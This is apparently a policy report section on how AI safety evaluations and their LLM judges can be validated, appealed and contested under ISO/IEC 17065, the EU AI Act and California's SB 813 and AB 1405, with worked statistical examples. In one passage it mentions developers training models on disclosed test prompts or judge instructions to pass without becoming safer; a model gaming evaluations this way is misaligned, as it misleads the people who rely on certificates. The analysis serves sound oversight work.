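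The only federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that is not legally enforceable. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If one of these auditors proved incompetent, the company that hired it would decide whether to replace it and what to do about its earlier reports.

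### An honest certifier with a faulty evaluator

All these laws apply to organisations, and none gives a regulator an explicit power to suspend an evaluator. A competent and honest certifier might therefore be able to keep using an invalid evaluator without giving anybody grounds to intervene, depending on how the fault arose. The table compares three hypothetical certifiers whose judge has missed many harmful outputs.

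| What the certifier did | EU AI Act | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about the fault and hid it | Clear grounds | Clear grounds: misrepresentation and lack of integrity | Probable violation, since reports must describe limitations |
| Never compared the judge with human labels | Probable grounds: competence and procedures | Probable grounds: standards and competence | Uncertain |
| Validated the judge properly, found that it failed on a new model, stopped using it and told its clients | No obvious grounds | No obvious grounds | No obvious grounds |

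The concern is therefore only partly right. A certifier that has never validated its evaluator is hard to call competent, however honest it is, and one that keeps using an evaluator it knows is invalid is even harder to defend. In the EU, an authority could also restrict a body from certifying the kind of system that its evaluator can't handle. In California, the agency could settle the second case by adding validation against human labels to its standards, which it could do by May 2027 without a new law. Failure to validate would then be a failure to follow appropriate standards, which is the first of the six matters.

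Suspending the third certifier would be a mistake, because it has done everything right and others would learn that reporting a fault means losing their business. But its old certificates still need to be reviewed, and in the EU, Article 36 requires the authority to assess a body's certificates only when the authority restricts, suspends or withdraws the body's designation. The Act separately requires a notified body to act on a certificate if it finds that the system no longer complies. That duty covers system C, but it is much less clear that it covers B and E, because the body would have found only that it doesn't know whether they comply.

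California's reporting schedule creates a further problem, because an IVO has to report changes to its methods only once a year. If the company that makes its judge updates the underlying model every few months, the IVO may have used several versions before the agency hears of the first. Registered auditors must report within 90 days any change that materially affects the information the state publishes about them, but it is unclear whether a new version of a judge would count. The agency could avoid the delay by asking for the evaluator's version in the application and requiring prompt notice of changes as a condition of designation.

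Acting against one organisation at a time also works badly when several use the same evaluator. Suppose five notified bodies rely on one commercial judge, and an authority suspends one of the bodies because of the judge's errors. The Act allows that body's clients to move to another notified body, which may be one of the other four and could pass their systems again using the same faulty judge. Every step would comply with Article 36, but the certificates would be no more reliable than before.

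Many countries avoid this in weights-and-measures law by approving types of instrument as well as supervising the people who use them. An authority that finds a fault in a type of scale can withdraw approval for that type, regardless of which shops own one. An AI regulator with a similar power could suspend a particular version of an evaluator for everyone and require each certifier to trace the results that version had produced. The regulator could act on suspicion, because no organisation would lose its designation. It would first need a register of which certifiers use which evaluators. In the meantime, an authority can ask a replacement body which evaluator it uses before letting that body take over any certificates.

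## Challenging an evaluation result

A developer that fails a safety test may try to get the result changed by arguing that the evaluator misjudged particular outputs, that the evaluator is invalid for this kind of system, or that the organisation running the test was biased or incompetent. Each argument needs its own evidence and leads to a different remedy.

| Challenge | Evidence needed | Remedy |
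|---|---|---|
| The evaluator misjudged these outputs | Blind human labels for a random sample of flagged and unflagged outputs | A corrected rate, and a new decision if the correction changes the outcome |
| The evaluator is invalid for this use | Its error rates on this kind of system, or proof that nobody measured them | A re-test with a valid evaluator and a look-back at similar systems |
| The organisation was biased or incompetent | Financial ties, missing records or departures from its own procedures | A repeat of the work by someone else, and a report to whoever supervises the organisation |

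Developers will often challenge a result with a list of wrong labels. Such a list proves little, because a good report already corrects for the evaluator's mistakes. In the earlier example, the evaluator flagged 300 of 1,000 outputs and the corrected rate was 14.3%. Suppose the developer proves that 50 of those flags were wrong. Subtracting them and applying the same correction gives (0.25 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 7.1%. This is half the true rate, because the original correction had already allowed for about 171 false alarms, including those 50.

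Evidence of bias doesn't prove that a score is wrong either. It is a reason to have someone else repeat the work.

### Appeals and complaints to the certifier

A developer can appeal to a certifier that follows ISO/IEC 17065, and anyone can complain to it. The certification company Bureau Veritas quotes the definitions of appeals and complaints from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 17000:2020. An appeal is a request from the organisation that was assessed, or whose product was assessed, for the certifier to reconsider a decision. A complaint is any other expression of dissatisfaction with the certifier's activities that calls for a response.

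The certifier itself decides both. Under the rules reproduced in a US Department of Agriculture checklist (USDA, 2019), the certifier must acknowledge a formal challenge and gather the information needed to decide it. People who took no part in the disputed certification must make or approve the decision, and they can't have worked for or advised the client in the previous two years. This protects against favouring the client, but reviewers may still be reluctant to overrule their colleagues.

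The certifier must tell an appellant the outcome, but must tell a complainant only "whenever possible". The standard sets no deadlines. Under its *Appeals Process*, the certifier NQA names the investigators, estimates how long they will take and keeps the appellant informed if they overrun.

The developer is entitled to some information before it appeals. In another copy of the requirements, from the certification system IECEx, the certifier must tell the developer about every nonconformity and give reasons for refusing a certificate. Neither duty mentions results for individual outputs, so a developer should have access to them written into its contract before the test.

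The rules may soon change. DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, accepted comments on the final draft of a new edition until 28 October. The rules don't bind someone who only publishes a leaderboard.

### Formal routes in Europe and California

Article 44 of the EU AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued". It does not specify who may appeal, to whom or by what deadline. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have made member states responsible for the procedure and opened it to parties with a legitimate interest in the decision, but the final text left out both provisions.

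A developer can surely appeal if a notified body refuses or withdraws its certificate. It is less clear whether a competitor or a member of the public can appeal against a certificate that the body has granted. Article 44's mention of issued certificates supports such an appeal, but it might refer only to developers contesting the conditions on their own certificates. The article also doesn't settle whether an appeal within the notified body is enough. The Commission can investigate a body's competence under Article 37, but this does not replace an appeal against a single result.

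California's AB 1405 offers no appeal against an audit result. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a way for "natural persons" to report misconduct by a registered auditor, so a company can't file a report in its own name, though one of its employees could. The agency can choose whether to investigate. Before removing an auditor from the registry, it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. If it finds that a licensed accountant has broken the rules, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which must then investigate.

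| Route | Who may use it | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal, ISO/IEC 17065 | The client | None in the standard | The certifier, using people uninvolved in the original work |
| Complaint, ISO/IEC 17065 | Anyone | None in the standard | The certifier, using people uninvolved in the original work |
| Appeal, AI Act Article 44 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Misconduct report, AB 1405 | Any natural person | None in the law | The Government Operations Agency, with the accountancy board for accountants |

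AB 1405 is more useful as a source of evidence. An auditor must give the audited company the audit results and the documentation needed to show their basis, which arguably includes the evaluator's labels. When registering, the auditor must also describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The agency will publish this description, though the auditor may redact trade secrets. A challenger could then compare the auditor's claims with the evaluator's performance on the disputed outputs.

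### An audit as evidence in court

Under the final text of SB 813, published by GovBuddy, the fact that an audit was performed in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

Legislators had considered much stronger protection for developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave immunity from civil claims over harm caused by certified AI. By May, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill instead offered the presumption of reasonable care that legislators later dropped. Exposing a faulty evaluator might not have helped an injured person under the March version, but it would have been one way to overcome the later presumption. The final rule leaves the court to weigh the audit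 along with the other evidence.

Mondaq considers the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording makes the fact of an audit relevant, but it does not guarantee that the audit's scores are accurate or require the auditor to be an IVO. An audit probably cannot qualify until the agency has identified a standard, and its criteria are not due until May 2027.

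An injured person could challenge the audit by showing that it did not follow the standard, covered an older version of the model, or relied on an evaluator that nobody had validated for the harm in question. Someone harmed by advice about suicide would want to know the evaluator's sensitivity on self-harm as well as its overall figure. The usual rules on expert evidence still apply to the score. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court held that trial judges should exclude expert opinion that is speculative or unsupported by the material it relies on. An expert who relied on an unvalidated evaluator would be open to that objection.

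The developer's best defence is a validation report on the same kind of output, with the counts, the intervals and a pass rule written before the test. CalMatters reports that a 2025 law, AB 316, bars developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which makes this evidence more important. An audit can also help the injured person. AB 1405 requires an auditor to recommend measures, where appropriate, for each deficiency it finds, and a developer that ignored the recommendations would have to explain why.

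### Disputes over public scores

Most disputes over benchmarks and rankings never reach a certifier or a court. A critic reports an error to the people who maintain the test, or publishes a re-analysis, and the maintainers or the developer may reply but are not required to. OpenZeppelin's published critique of EVMbench, for example, included no response from the benchmark's makers.

One dispute changed a ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people rather than software judge the answers. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place score for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. Users noticed that the ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released for download. LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes, and updated its rules. It also added the released version, which came in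 32nd. The original votes may still have been accurate for the experimental version.

OpenAI's re-analysis of ARC-AGI-3 found that two harness settings tripled its scores, but the standard score for GPT-5.6 Sol did not change. ARC Prize kept its standard harness and separately reported GPT-6 Astra's result with those settings.

This was the right way to handle it. OpenAI had shown that its models did better under other conditions, which is no reason to change a score measured correctly under the standard ones. In Meta's case, people were applying the score to a different model from the one tested.

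An error report is easiest to act on if it identifies the test item, the model's output and the evaluator's version, and explains what the label should have been. It should also estimate the effect on the score. Epoch AI's practice of publishing a change log and re-grading every affected model is a good way to respond, because it also corrects the scores of models whose developers never complained.

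### A challenge from start to finish

Suppose a certifier permits at most 5% harmful outputs and passes a system only if the top of the 95% interval is below that limit. It tests a pharmacy chatbot on 2,000 prompts, and its evaluator flags 240 of the replies (12%). The certifier corrects this rate using the evaluator's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 from its calibration set. It reports a corrected rate of (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 8.2%, so the chatbot fails.

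The developer asks for the individual outputs and labels, along with the evaluator's version and instructions. Its staff read the 240 flagged replies and conclude that only 75 are harmful, because the evaluator often flags correct information about drug doses. Their reading justifies a review, but the 3.8% rate they claim is a poor estimate because they have an interest in the result and read none of the unflagged replies.

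The two sides agree on labelling rules before anyone looks at more cases. An outside organisation then draws 120 of the 240 flagged replies and 400 of the 1,760 unflagged ones at random and shuffles them together. Two pharmacists label them without seeing the evaluator's verdicts or knowing which side hopes for which answer. They find 48 harmful replies among the flagged ones (40%) and four among the unflagged ones (1%). Weighting each group by its share of all replies gives

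0.12 × 0.40 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 5.7%.

The 95% interval is about 4.2% to 7.1%. The developer was right that the evaluator had raised more false alarms than the certifier assumed: its specificity on this chatbot was about 92%, not 95%. But the chatbot still doesn't pass, because the interval includes rates above the 5% limit. Without the unflagged replies, the estimate would have been 4.8%, below the limit.

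The certifier replaces 8.2% with 5.7% in its report and reviews other medical systems it has tested with this evaluator. The refusal stands for now, but the developer gets a larger re-test because the sample was too small to settle the question. The re-test uses new prompts because the developer has read the old ones. The evaluator flags 720 of 6,000 new replies. The pharmacists label all 720 and 2,000 of the unflagged replies, and find 228 harmful replies among the flagged ones and 10 among the unflagged ones.

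| Basis for the estimate | Harmful replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's original correction | 8.2% | Not recalculated |
| Developer's reading of the flagged replies | 3.8% | Not meaningful |
| Blind labels for flagged and unflagged replies | 5.7% | 4.2% to 7.1% |
| Re-test on new prompts | 4.2% | 3.7% to 4.8% |

The chatbot passes. At two minutes per reply, the first sample took each pharmacist about 17 hours and the re-test about 91. It would be fair for the certifier to pay for the first sample, because its error rates were wrong for this chatbot.

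Re-testing a system gives a bad one another chance to pass, just as re-testing an evaluator does. The certifier should therefore set a limit on re-tests in advance and publish every result.

### What a challenger needs to see

The developer needed to see some test items to make its case, but developers can train their models to do well on items they have seen. If the certifier discloses all 2,000 prompts after every dispute, it will soon run out of usable prompts.

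The certifier can disclose far fewer prompts. With its original error rates, it would have expected about 38% of the flagged replies to be false alarms, or 19 in a random 50. The true share was about 60%, or 30 in 50. If the original error rates had been right, the chance of 30 or more false alarms would have been well under 1%, so 50 flagged replies would have been enough to justify the review. Measuring the harm rate took many more labels, but only the independent labellers needed to see those replies. The certifier would have to retire just the 50 prompts it had disclosed.

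Keeping the test prompts secret also offers less protection if the tests run through the developer's own service, because the developer may have logged them. The certifier then depends on the developer's promise not to keep the prompts, so withholding them from an appeal achieves little. A certifier may still prefer to show the judge's instructions only to an independent expert, because a developer that knows them could train its model to satisfy the judge without making the model safer.

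Outsiders have a harder time challenging a result. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certifier must keep what it learns about a client confidential unless the client has published it or agreed to its release, or the law requires disclosure. An outsider could therefore complain about a certificate without seeing the outputs behind it, just as readers of the redacted OpenAI pilot could not assess the missing findings.

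### People affected by a wrong pass

Developers appeal against failures but have no reason to appeal against a pass they did not deserve, so appeals can make certificates less reliable. Suppose a certifier tests 1,000 systems, half of which meet its limit, and gets 10% of the results wrong. It passes 450 systems correctly and 50 wrongly, so 10% of its certificates are wrong. If all 500 rejected developers appeal and 10% of the appeals are also decided wrongly, 45 good systems and 45 bad ones pass on appeal. The certifier has then issued 590 certificates, of which 95 (16%) are wrong. Even if only 1% of the appeals were decided wrongly, about 10% of the certificates would still be wrong, because nobody had challenged the original 50.

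People harmed by one of those systems can complain under ISO/IEC 17065. If the complaint shows that the system doesn't meet the requirements, the certifier must decide what to do, which may include suspending or withdrawing the certificate. But only the client can appeal. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, but it doesn't give them a right to have the system re-tested. In California, people harmed by a system can report an auditor's misconduct, but an honest mistake by a properly validated judge probably wouldn't count as misconduct.

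Someone may be able to obtain the evidence through the courts, but only after suffering harm. A revised EU product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. If the producer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective, although the producer can rebut that presumption.

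People can challenge a system earlier if they can test it themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. Users only had to upload photographs to see this. A rejected job applicant, however, sees one decision and can't tell from it whether the system's error rate is unacceptable.

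A certifier could do some of this work for them by having people relabel outputs from a random sample of the systems it has passed, using the same blind procedure as in an appeal. It should also accept complaints from groups such as patients' organisations and unions, which can collect cases that no individual would see.
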